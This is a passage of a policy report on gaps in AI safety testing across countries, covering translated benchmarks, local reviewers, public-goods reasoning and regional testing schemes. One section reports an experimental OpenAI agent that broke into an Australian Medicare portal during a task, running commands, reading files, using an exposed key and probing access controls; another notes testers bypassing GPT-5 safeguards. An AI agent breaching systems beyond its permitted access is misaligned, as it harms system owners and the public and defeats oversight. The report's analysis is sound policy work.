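A translated test keeps the assumptions of its original writers. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), for example, measures stereotypes about groups familiar in the United States. Each question comes with a short scene, which has two versions. One leaves out the answer, so a model that picks somebody is relying on a stereotype. The other includes the answer, to test whether the model can read the scene correctly.

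A test question written for India might describe two job applicants, a Brahmin and a Dalit, from the top and bottom of the caste hierarchy, and ask which of them lied on the application form. If the description doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Translating the original test would not produce this question, because caste is not one of its categories.

*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) is the Indian adaptation that Dias cites to show how long such work can take. The researchers wrote new question templates on subjects such as caste and region, then translated the test into seven Indian languages. It has 49,108 examples in each of eight languages, including English. They tested five families of models and found persistent bias, especially about disability, religion and sexual orientation. Caste, the most obvious gap in the original test, was not among those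 three categories. The pattern of bias also changed when questions used people's names instead of naming their group, which matters in India because a surname can reveal a person's caste or religion.

Even within India, testers disagree about what to include. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) describes a testing framework whose bias module is also called BharatBBQ. Its 13 categories include tribal communities and the urban-rural divide, but not sexual orientation. A model could do well on one BharatBBQ and badly on the other. Given these two tests, Mayank Vatsa's remark that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark is true only if bias tests don't count as safety benchmarks.

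Small translation errors can also spoil a test. In the Network's Malay version, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. A model that refused in English but agreed to help in Malay would have looked less safe in Malay, although the request was different. For the Hindi agent test, reviewers deliberately departed from literal translation and replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise.

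The same problem can put patients at risk. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has the transcript of the launch of a research network in February 2026, where Rachel Sibande, who works on AI in Africa for the Gates Foundation, gave an example from Malawi. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken needs to go to a clinic, but the local expression for waters breaking translates literally as "I have thrown away water". A chatbot that took this literally would miss the emergency. Sibande did not report a test of this risk, but a safety benchmark made up of translated English questions would be unlikely to include the phrase.

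A test in a given language may also not cover everyone who speaks it. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said at the same event that the Kiswahili spoken in Nairobi is completely different from that of Mombasa. The Farsi part of the conversation test used formal Farsi, although people may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which differs substantially.

What counts as harmful also varies, and better translation can't solve that problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the same answer can carry little risk in one place and be dangerous in another, depending on local laws, infrastructure and customs.

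### How much the results say about today's models

These results don't show how large the gap is in the best models of December 2026, because Mistral Large and Gemma 2 date from 2024 and Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. Newer models usually understand more languages, which should help them recognise harmful requests but also makes any harmful answers they give more useful. There is some reason for optimism, since South Korea's institute found that larger models generally passed more agent tasks than smaller versions of the same model, with one exception in the fraud tasks.

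The two exercises covered 11 languages between them. Kiswahili was the only African language included, of the more than 2,000 documented on the continent, and none was indigenous to the Americas. The reported scores come from a single run in each language. The conversation test used separate prompts, while a real user may lead a model towards a harmful answer over a long exchange.

Most importantly for the medicines chatbot, the tests measured misuse and leaks, not medical mistakes, so a model that refused every harmful request in Guaraní could still give a patient the wrong dose of paracetamol.

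### Whether testers need to be local

In the joint tests, Canadian staff reviewed Telugu and Singaporean staff reviewed Hindi, without any Indian institution taking part. They found mistakes that the automatic graders had missed. This is strong evidence for using reviewers who speak the language, and it shows that a country can get useful information about a model from speakers abroad.

However, those speakers may judge by the wrong country's rules. Canada's reviewer translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewer pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, which made the test invalid there. Someone assessing the model for use in Hong Kong would have had to check Hong Kong's law separately.

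Local people are also more likely to know which dangers to test for. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's fraud tasks covered the only risks defined from African contexts in the three African safety projects. A Kiswahili speaker in Canada could have marked the answers, but might not have thought of a scam involving M-Pesa.

Adan and colleagues argue that testers also need control over the computers, models and funding. In their 12 projects, Africans who designed a test without controlling those resources never achieved more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Their finding is a good reason to worry about whether Kenya could repeat the tests alone, but it doesn't show that local control makes results more accurate.

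An experiment could help settle whether Telugu speakers abroad can check a model's answers as well as reviewers in India can. Reviewers in Hyderabad and Ottawa could mark the same Telugu answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third group could check every disagreement. If both teams found the same faults, Indian users could rely on speakers abroad for that kind of test. Faults that only the Hyderabad team found would make the case for local reviewers much stronger.

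The six-language test of Llama took about two hours on an ordinary computer, so a university team in Nairobi or Asunción could run a similar first test on a small open-weight model without spending much. The team would then need people to read the answers, and the joint tests give no reason to trust an automatic grader with a mixture of Spanish and Guaraní.

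## What uneven coverage means for safety worldwide

When a developer fixes a faulty model, its users everywhere are safer, but an audit of a medicines chatbot in Leeds does little for patients in Asunción. Most countries can't test AI, and how much that matters therefore depends on which kinds of protection extend across borders.

A public good is something people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for anyone else, and a repaired AI model comes close to being one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety may be underfunded by default because each country can wait for another to pay, and it proposes a joint research project as a remedy.

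### How countries' efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the amount of a public good people provide depends on how their contributions combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three cases with city walls. If a city has several walls, only the highest one matters ("best shot"). If it has one wall and safety depends on the wall's overall strength, every builder's work counts ("total effort"). If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who does the least ("weakest link").

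In a best-shot case, the contributor with the most to gain for its money does the work and everyone else relies on it. It does too little, because it stops once another pound of spending brings it less than a pound of benefit, even if other countries would have gained twenty. In a weakest-link case, no contributor can leave the job to others, and none gains by doing more than the least willing one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link cases and the most in best-shot ones, as predicted. Their subjects were individual people, and governments may behave differently.

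AI assurance includes all of these cases. Finding a flaw that affects every user is close to a best-shot problem, because one good tester is enough. Testing a model in more languages is closer to a total-effort problem, because each language adds something. Containing a runaway incident can be a weakest-link problem if one country's failure to act lets it spread again. Many real problems fall in between. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe "weaker-link" goods, for which the weakest contribution matters most but the others still count. Their examples of international problems include computer viruses.

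### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They also assume independence, meaning that one tester's or country's success doesn't affect another's chances.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw visible everywhere: a weak tester joins a strong one | 80% chance of detection | 82% |
| A flaw visible only locally: the same weak tester starts work | 0% chance of detection | 10% |
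| Ten countries must all contain an incident: one becomes much weaker | 60% chance of containment | 32% |

The strong tester finds a flaw of this kind 80 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent. If the flaw appears in every language, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of cases, so together they find it in 82 per cent, and the weak tester adds only 2 percentage points. If the flaw appears only in Guaraní, which the strong tester never tries, the weak tester raises detection from zero to 10 per cent, a gain five times as large.

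For containment, each of the ten countries has a 95 per cent chance of success, so the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. If one country's chance falls to 50 per cent, the chance that all ten succeed falls to about 32 per cent. A donor could then add about three percentage points to that figure by raising the weak country's chance from 50 to 55 per cent, but less than two by raising another country's from 95 to 100.

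The weakest assumption is that institutes find flaws independently and that countries succeed or fail independently. A new institute that copied the strong one's tests would find the same flaws, leaving detection at 80 per cent. If it found entirely different flaws, detection would rise to 90 per cent. Countries can also succeed or fail together. If all ten relied solely on the same software patch, the chance of containment would be 95 per cent rather than 60.

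### How many institutes the world needs

People in nearly every country use models from the same few developers, which is the best argument for relying on a few strong institutes. When British testers examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, they found several ways around its safeguards. One defeated every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when the model launched, according to EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025). Such a patch also protects users in countries like Paraguay. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends his country's institute on the grounds that it works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people use a model. The institute also reported that its testers needed several hours to find a way around all of a newer model's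 safety rules, compared with minutes for earlier models.

Narayan was not arguing that other countries should do without institutes, and the campaigners behind the GPT-5 press release wanted one for Australia. The argument also depends on strong testers having access to the model, which isn't guaranteed, as Britain's loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 showed. A second strong tester could carry on if the first lost access. With the invented numbers, two testers who each find 80 per cent of flaws would find 96 per cent between them, though neither would notice a flaw that appears only in Guaraní.

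Rudra Chaudhuri argues in the Hindustan Times that India needs its own institute, and his strongest reason is military. A system that might one day inform decisions about the use of force should not be tested only by the company selling it. A foreign institute is a poor substitute because India would have to show it how the army planned to use the system. Chaudhuri wants the institute to have the standing of India's atomic energy and space agencies, and thinks it could set benchmarks for other developing countries. His case is good for a country as large as India but weaker for a country of seven million such as Paraguay, where Indian benchmarks could fit as badly as British ones.

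Orembo would prefer a single institute under the African Union that shares scarce experts, because a sophisticated testing body in each of Africa's 54 countries is unlikely to be feasible. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) had already called for an African institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum. Only 26.8 per cent of the states it looked at showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

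Countries could also share evaluation methods without sharing an institute. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that small coalitions should agree on how to evaluate AI, so that a developer in a poorer country can satisfy several regulators without paying for the same certification twice. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica proposed reaching a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and methods for testing in many languages.

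Pooling testing across countries also has limits. Twenty-five languages are a small fraction of those spoken in Africa, although the 25 most widely spoken would cover a much larger share of its people. An institute in Addis Ababa could test a chatbot in Hausa or Amharic, but it could not make a Kenyan lender open its credit-scoring system for testing unless Kenyan law allowed it. Member governments would have to agree on who pays and whose languages to test first.

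The opposite worry is that many new institutes would repeat one another's work and spread experts too thinly. Orembo's doubts about 54 separate institutes and Chatham House's concern about duplicate certification both support this worry, though neither source opposes new testing bodies as such. Even rich countries are short of testers. When the Australian government announced more model testing in November 2026, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the testers would come from, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

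Whether spreading experts out does harm depends on the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten experts has a 15 per cent chance of finding a flaw alone. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 80 per cent, whether they sit in one office or ten, provided that they all have access to the model and work independently. Putting experts together helps when a test needs a biologist, a programmer and a large computing budget at once, as many tests of frontier models do. It helps much less when someone has to read a chatbot's answers in Yoruba. Having a few large teams therefore makes most sense for testing dangerous capabilities, and having many small ones makes most sense for testing languages and local systems.

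### Which risks an institute should look for

A new institute with ten staff has to choose between testing whether models can help build weapons and checking what AI does in local banks and clinics. In her July 2026 essay, Orembo argues that the global safety agenda focuses on measuring what models can do and overlooks harms from their deployment. A model that passes every frontier test can still do harm elsewhere because the institutions around it are different. She cites a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

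Her most original point is that safety rules depend on other institutions, so a country that adopts another's rules doesn't necessarily get the same protection. A company's transparency report, for example, is useful where journalists read it, a regulator can act on it and a court will hear a complaint, but it may change nothing where those institutions are weak.

Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland, takes the opposite view. In a press release, EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), he accepted that all of AI's challenges need attention but said Australia's institute must concentrate on risks likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm. His colleague Michael Noetel supported this on practical grounds, saying that other parts of the Australian government already dealt with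 current risks, while an institute would need leaders who could negotiate with Silicon Valley for access.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), made a similar choice. Its first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second deals only with risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope complements the UN panel's work. Both this choice and Saeri's argument predate Orembo's essay, so neither responds to it.

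Noetel's division of labour makes sense in Australia. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* puts the attorney-general in charge of privacy and automated government decisions, and the communications minister in charge of a duty of care for online companies. In a country without effective regulators, nobody would deal with credit scoring or medical mistranslation if the institute had the remit Saeri wants.

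Orembo calls the concern about catastrophic risks legitimate. A pathogen designed with AI would not stop at Kenya's border. But a small Kenyan team would probably add little by repeating British tests for biological weapons, while its check of a local credit-scoring system might be the only one done.

The size of the harm could reverse that conclusion. Suppose that one flaw would kill a million people and another would kill a thousand, and that finding a flaw prevents the deaths. Raising the chance of finding the first flaw by two percentage points would save 20,000 lives on average, while raising the chance of finding the second by ten points would save 100. This comparison assumes that both flaws exist. Much of the disagreement is about how likely the catastrophic one is, which nobody knows.

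Some institutes will try to do both. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) reports that Kate Conroy, who runs Australia's institute, plans to cover frontier risks as well as immediate harms, particularly those that affect vulnerable people. Her budget is A$29.4 million over four years, and Weatherall doubts this is enough.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

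Australia already had an AI safety institute when an American company's agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Shepparton News reported that the government had appointed Conroy in May.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figures from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It then found a way to run commands on the website's server, where it read internal files and source code and wrote new files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had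 reached anyone's medical records.

The dates below, in Australian time, come mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
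| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

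The institute learned of the incident after about 92 days, and for the first 83 OpenAI had told nobody in the Australian government. Officials then depended on the company to explain what had happened. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, at first called the agents' contact with three other Australian sites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health database and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the national health statistics agency.

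A stronger Australian institute would probably not have prevented the break-in. Institutes test models that developers are about to release, and OpenAI had no plan to release this one. The agent also acted during training and evaluation on OpenAI's own systems, which Australian testers could not monitor, so people at OpenAI were best placed to stop it. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments, and says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

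The Australian government could have protected the portal itself, an outdated system, with ordinary cyber security work. An official advisory, described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, told agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected basics. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that an inquiry would also ask why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion.

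An institute could have helped with the response. If it had agreed with OpenAI on whom to call and how quickly, the right officials could have known about the warning the same day, instead of leaving it unread in a public inbox. That would have saved nine days, but none of the 83 unless the agreement also required OpenAI to report sooner. The institute also had relevant knowledge. Its first publication, which GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered on 12 August, was about the risks of AI agents that interact across organisations. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by that day, but the institute did not hear of it until more than five weeks later.

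Testing public models might also give some warning. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Straits Times that tests should examine how an agent completes a task, not only whether it does. Such a test could reveal that a company's agents tend to treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around, which would give officials a reason to ask about the models the company keeps in-house. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that experts also called for more money and staff for the institute.

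In November the government also announced a regulator for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, with financial penalties and a duty to report incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The institute would carry out independent assessments, and companies that refused them could face penalties. The government accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps against a model's harmful conduct. The proposed offence resembles the negligence rule that Varian recommends for weakest-link problems, in which someone who took less than due care pays for the failure. Parliament won't receive the bill for the AI standards until 2027.

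The incident is good evidence that harm can cross a border without anyone intending it, although this harm was minor. It does little to show that a lack of testers in poor countries endangers everyone else, because the agent came from a company in the United States, which has a testing centre, and broke into a system in Australia, which has an institute. The incident also does not clearly support either side of the dispute over risks, since the damage required both a model that ignored limits and a badly protected website.

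### Whether exclusion makes safety rules less legitimate

Some critics object to uneven coverage even if it makes nobody less safe. They think people who live with AI should have a say in what counts as safe. Test results can't settle this objection, because it is about who has the right to decide.

There is evidence that governments feel excluded. Orembo reports that at the Geneva dialogue, a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and a South African speaker demanded rules that reflect conditions in developing countries. Their complaints don't show that excluded countries ignore the rules or that wider membership would improve compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues that a joint safety project would eventually need broad membership for developers around the world to accept its research, which is plausible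 but still a prediction.

Survey evidence on whether AI safety institutes increase trust in AI is limited. In a University of Queensland survey from November 2025, 90 per cent of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working on AI risks. The question was hypothetical and put to people in only one rich country, and the figure appeared in an EIN Presswire release from campaigners who wanted the institute. A better test would be to survey people before and after an institute opened, using the same questions, and compare the change with that in a similar country without one.

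### Whether companies move to lightly checked markets

A separate claim is that companies will take risky AI to countries that can't check it, whether to train a model, release it there first, or sell a product that would fail an audit elsewhere. This is more plausible for a firm that wants to test a welfare score or a face recognition system on real people, because it needs a government that will allow the test. A frontier developer has little need to move, since it can serve users almost anywhere from data centres in the United States.

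Neither Orembo nor Chaudhuri names a company that chose a country because its checks were weak. Published audits are scarce in developing countries, which would make such choices hard to spot, but that scarcity isn't evidence that companies make them. A convincing case would need documents showing the motive, or a change in where companies launched products after one country tightened its rules.

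Australia may soon provide some evidence. Its government is trying to attract companies to train models there, because it believes this would give officials more access and influence, while it prepares stricter rules for the same companies. If developers delayed releases in Australia or cancelled plans to train there after the law took effect, but did not do so in similar countries, that would support the claim. Researchers would still have to find out whether the work had moved to a country with weaker checks.

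## What has been tried to widen coverage

Governments, universities and aid agencies have started several schemes to help countries that can't yet test AI themselves. Most began in 2025 or 2026, too recently for large results. So far the schemes have produced mainly declarations, launches and plans. No one is known to have measured whether any of them has made a country better able to test a model or audit a system.

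| Attempt | Date | Who takes part | Money made public | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Declaration in October 2025 | Southeast Asian governments | Unclear | Agreed, with a formal start promised for 2026 |
| African AI Safety Institute | Proposed in 2025 | None yet | Unclear | Proposal |
| Eswatini AI Safety and Standards Centre | October 2026 | Eswatini's standards body and AICE Africa | Unclear | Launched, but its laboratory is only proposed |
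| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | September 2025 | University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance | Unclear | Launched, with a three-year plan |
| AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact | 2025 | British and Canadian aid bodies and a charity | £2.75 million | Announced |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | February 2026 | Research groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Unclear | Launched, with five projects planned |
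| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Governments, companies and researchers | Unclear | First meeting held |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Recommended in 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | In preparation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed in July 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Regional pooling

Southeast Asian governments have agreed on a shared body but have been slow to open it. Their leaders adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. Its members are supposed to share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop safeguards. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders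 left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. The Malaysian government, which leads the project, also expects partnerships with companies, universities and governments outside the region, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*.

Two days after the summit, The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025) reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had promised that the headquarters would open early in 2026. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported that the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January. But the network still did not formally exist in July, when ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* that governments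 would establish it "within this year".

A delay of a few months is normal when governments have to agree on a budget. The network's larger problem is that Singapore is the only ASEAN country with a staffed AI safety institute. Malaysia, the host, announced its own only in July 2026, so Singapore's testers would probably do most of the technical work at first.

Singapore has already done useful work for its neighbours without the network. Dias lists a red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region and SEA-HELM, a set of tests in several Southeast Asian languages. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 testing firms from nine places. One lesson was that acceptable error rates differ sharply between a clinic and a customer service desk, so testers need to examine the whole product in its setting. Josephine Teo, Singapore's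 digital minister, has promised more shared language models and governance toolkits, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Singapore's regional language model, SEA-LION, has had more than 200,000 downloads, which is evidence of demand for shared tools but not of safer AI.

In a similar proposal, African researchers Segun and colleagues call for an African AI Safety Institute, public education about AI, and a policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first. They note that Africa has computer security incident response teams, but that none hosts an AI safety office. Such a team would be a sensible host, since Germany opened its institute quickly by using staff at its cyber security agency. No African government or regional body is known to have committed money to the proposal.

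The centre in Eswatini, a country of about 1.2 million people, is smaller but has opened. The Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, launched it on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica, the authority is to provide leadership and knowledge of standards, while AICE Africa trains staff and does the technical work. The centre will begin by modernising the authority, partly with EswasaOne, an AI platform for handling certification, inspections and questions about standards. This may make the authority more efficient, but it doesn't involve testing AI systems for safety.

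Testing is supposed to come later. The Standard reports that the proposed laboratory would develop shared test methods and write a report on the state of AI standards in Africa. The partners also want to train auditors and regulators. They are considering certification, but acknowledge that it will have to wait until they have validated methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation. The two international standards they plan to use cover how organisations manage AI and its risks, so the laboratory would need other methods to check a chatbot's answers in Swazi, the national language. EswasaOne would be a good first system to test, because the authority controls it and could publish the results. The partners have announced a summit for July 2027, and a published test of one real system by then would be good evidence of progress.

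### Research networks and aid

The University of Cape Town launched its African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, in the last week of September 2025. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) describes a three-year plan for research, training and influence on policy. The hub belongs to AI for Development, a British and Canadian aid programme with about a dozen such laboratories worldwide. According to iAfrica, the hub has promised open-access research and tools that detect AI risks in several African languages. Judging the hub fairly would mean waiting until 2028 and checking whether any regulator, hospital or company uses those tools.

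The same programme's donors are also funding research on whether AI products help people. The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact has £2.75 million (about $3.7 million), including £1 million from Britain's foreign ministry. Two research organisations, J-PAL and IDinsight, will run experiments on AI tools in Africa and Asia. In a typical experiment, researchers might give the medicines chatbot to 50 randomly chosen clinics and compare their patients with those of 50 clinics without it. This could show whether patients make fewer mistakes with their medicines, which testing the model alone cannot show.

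But such an experiment is a poor way to find rare dangerous answers. If one in every 10,000 of the chatbot's answers were dangerous and 2,000 patients each asked one question, there would be an 82 per cent chance that the researchers saw no dangerous answers. A safety tester can look for them deliberately. A country therefore needs both kinds of work, but the alliance pays for only one.

Aid agencies could use the same method on their own training schemes. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, has taught Indonesian officials in courses of two and four days. Dias presents the courses as a success, but showing this would require a practical exercise, such as finding the faults in a sample audit report. The organisers could give the exercise to officials who had taken the course and to others still on a waiting list, then compare the results.

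The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is mainly a group of research organisations. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at IIT Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance. At the launch in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab announced five projects for the coming year, which Digital Watch records:

- tests of AI in many languages
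- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools give health workers what they need

The guidelines for buyers may prove the most useful, because a government doesn't need a new law or a laboratory to refuse to buy a system whose supplier won't let anyone test it. The network also hopes to build on a voluntary promise that large AI companies made at the same summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

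Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried about the number of networks starting at once, including others in Africa, China and the UN. The African projects share many people. The Global Center on AI Governance helped to launch both the Cape Town hub and the Global South network, and its researchers and Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town are among those proposing the African institute. This overlap should make it easier to avoid duplicating work, but counting three separate projects would overstate how many Africans have the time and skills to do the testing.

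### The United Nations and China

The UN's forums are most useful to countries that had no part in earlier talks. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Kao, it closed with the message that success would depend partly on what governments did before meeting again in 2027. Chatham House describes the main proposal as a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and help countries make their rules compatible. It would not create a global regulator or bind the United States and China. A country such as Paraguay could help agree on what an incident report should contain, but the talks would not give it more testers.

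The UN's scientific panel prepared a preliminary report for the meeting. It found no robust way to evaluate AI agents. It also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary. A government without its own experts can use the panel's work to decide which risks to worry about, but it would still need someone to find out whether those risks exist in its own hospitals or welfare offices.

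Funding is the weakest part of the UN's effort. Dias reports that the UN is setting up a Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, but does not say how large it will be. Dias wants AI assurance to be one of the fund's main purposes. Without such a commitment, governments might well spend the money on building and using AI, which brings more visible benefits than testing it.

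In July 2025 China's government proposed a rival project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way for developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. Chatham House thinks the UN process can't compete with WAICO or with Pax Silica, an American-led grouping. It is less clear what WAICO offers members that want to test AI. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so members don't need WAICO's permission to examine them. Training and computing power would be more valuable, if the recipients were free to publish faults in Chinese products.

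### The main proposals

The first five rows below are Dias's strategies for developing countries. The sixth is Galdon Clavell and Magaard's proposal. Several organisations have suggested the last two, which are ways of sharing resources.

| Proposal | Obstacle it would reduce | Obstacle it would leave | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess national AI risks | Ignorance of which systems matter most | Nobody to test those systems | Mostly staff time |
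| Choose suitable methods | Time spent inventing tests | Work to adapt tests to local conditions | Much of the software is free |
| Build capacity | Too few skilled people and computers | Skilled people moving abroad | Unclear |
| Set rules or standards | Weak demand for testing | Enforcement and foreign pressure | Unclear |
| Cooperate with other countries | Duplicated work and weak bargaining power | Dependence on partners | Unclear |
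| Make funding conditional on independent evaluation | Weak demand and secret results | Systems that no outside funder pays for | A share of each project's budget |
| Share test sets | The cost of writing tests | Too few people to judge the answers | Unclear |
| Share computing | Too few chips | No early access to closed models | Commercial rental costs $500 to $64,000 a month |

Dias lists options to choose from but doesn't give an overall cost. The national risk assessment is the best place to start because it is fairly cheap and affects every later choice. In Latin America, researchers often couldn't find out who ran a public algorithm or whether it was still in use. A finance ministry could correct that in its own country by asking every department to list its AI systems and what each is used to decide.

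A new team can also save money by using free tools. Britain's and Singapore's testing software is open to everyone, and so is Anthropic's Petri. Writing test questions takes more work. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people affected by online abuse to write questions about hate speech and sex-related crimes. They produced about 1,000 questions, all reviewed and translated by people. Testers anywhere can reuse such a set, but a developer can also train a model on it, after which a good score means little. Countries that share test sets would therefore need to keep some questions secret.

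Sharing computers requires more trust, because somebody has to decide whose work runs first. Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions" and gives the example of Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Most such schemes exist to build AI, so testers may have to wait behind companies and universities training models unless the agreement reserves time for testing.

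Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask development banks, aid agencies and foundations to write five conditions into their grants and loans. Funders would require an independent evaluation suited to the AI system's power over people, paid for from the project's budget. The evaluators would focus on what happens to the people affected. Funders would also add AI risks to their existing project checks, agree in advance to publish the findings, and pay for tools that anyone can reuse with any model.

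Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that $350 million to $600 million a year goes to AI in development projects. About a dozen institutions provide most of that money, and the pair know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's environmental and social rules, which have shaped big building projects for a generation, don't mention AI. The boards of a few institutions could therefore change a large share of projects without waiting for dozens of parliaments to pass laws.

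Their best evidence that such conditions work comes from medicine. In 2005 leading journals began to reject clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share with positive results fell from 57 per cent before registration became compulsory to 8 per cent afterwards. A likely reason is that researchers had to name their main outcome in advance and could no longer pick a flattering one later, though other changes in heart research may explain part of the fall. Registering a trial is also much easier than auditing an AI system, so the comparison is stronger evidence that gatekeepers can change behaviour than of what an audit rule would achieve.

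Enforcement is the strongest part of the proposal. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that researchers' compliance with rules on free public access to their papers rose above 80 per cent once funders tied grant payments to it. Employers faced no comparable pressure under New York's law on hiring algorithms, and few published an audit. A development bank could withhold the next instalment until the report was public.

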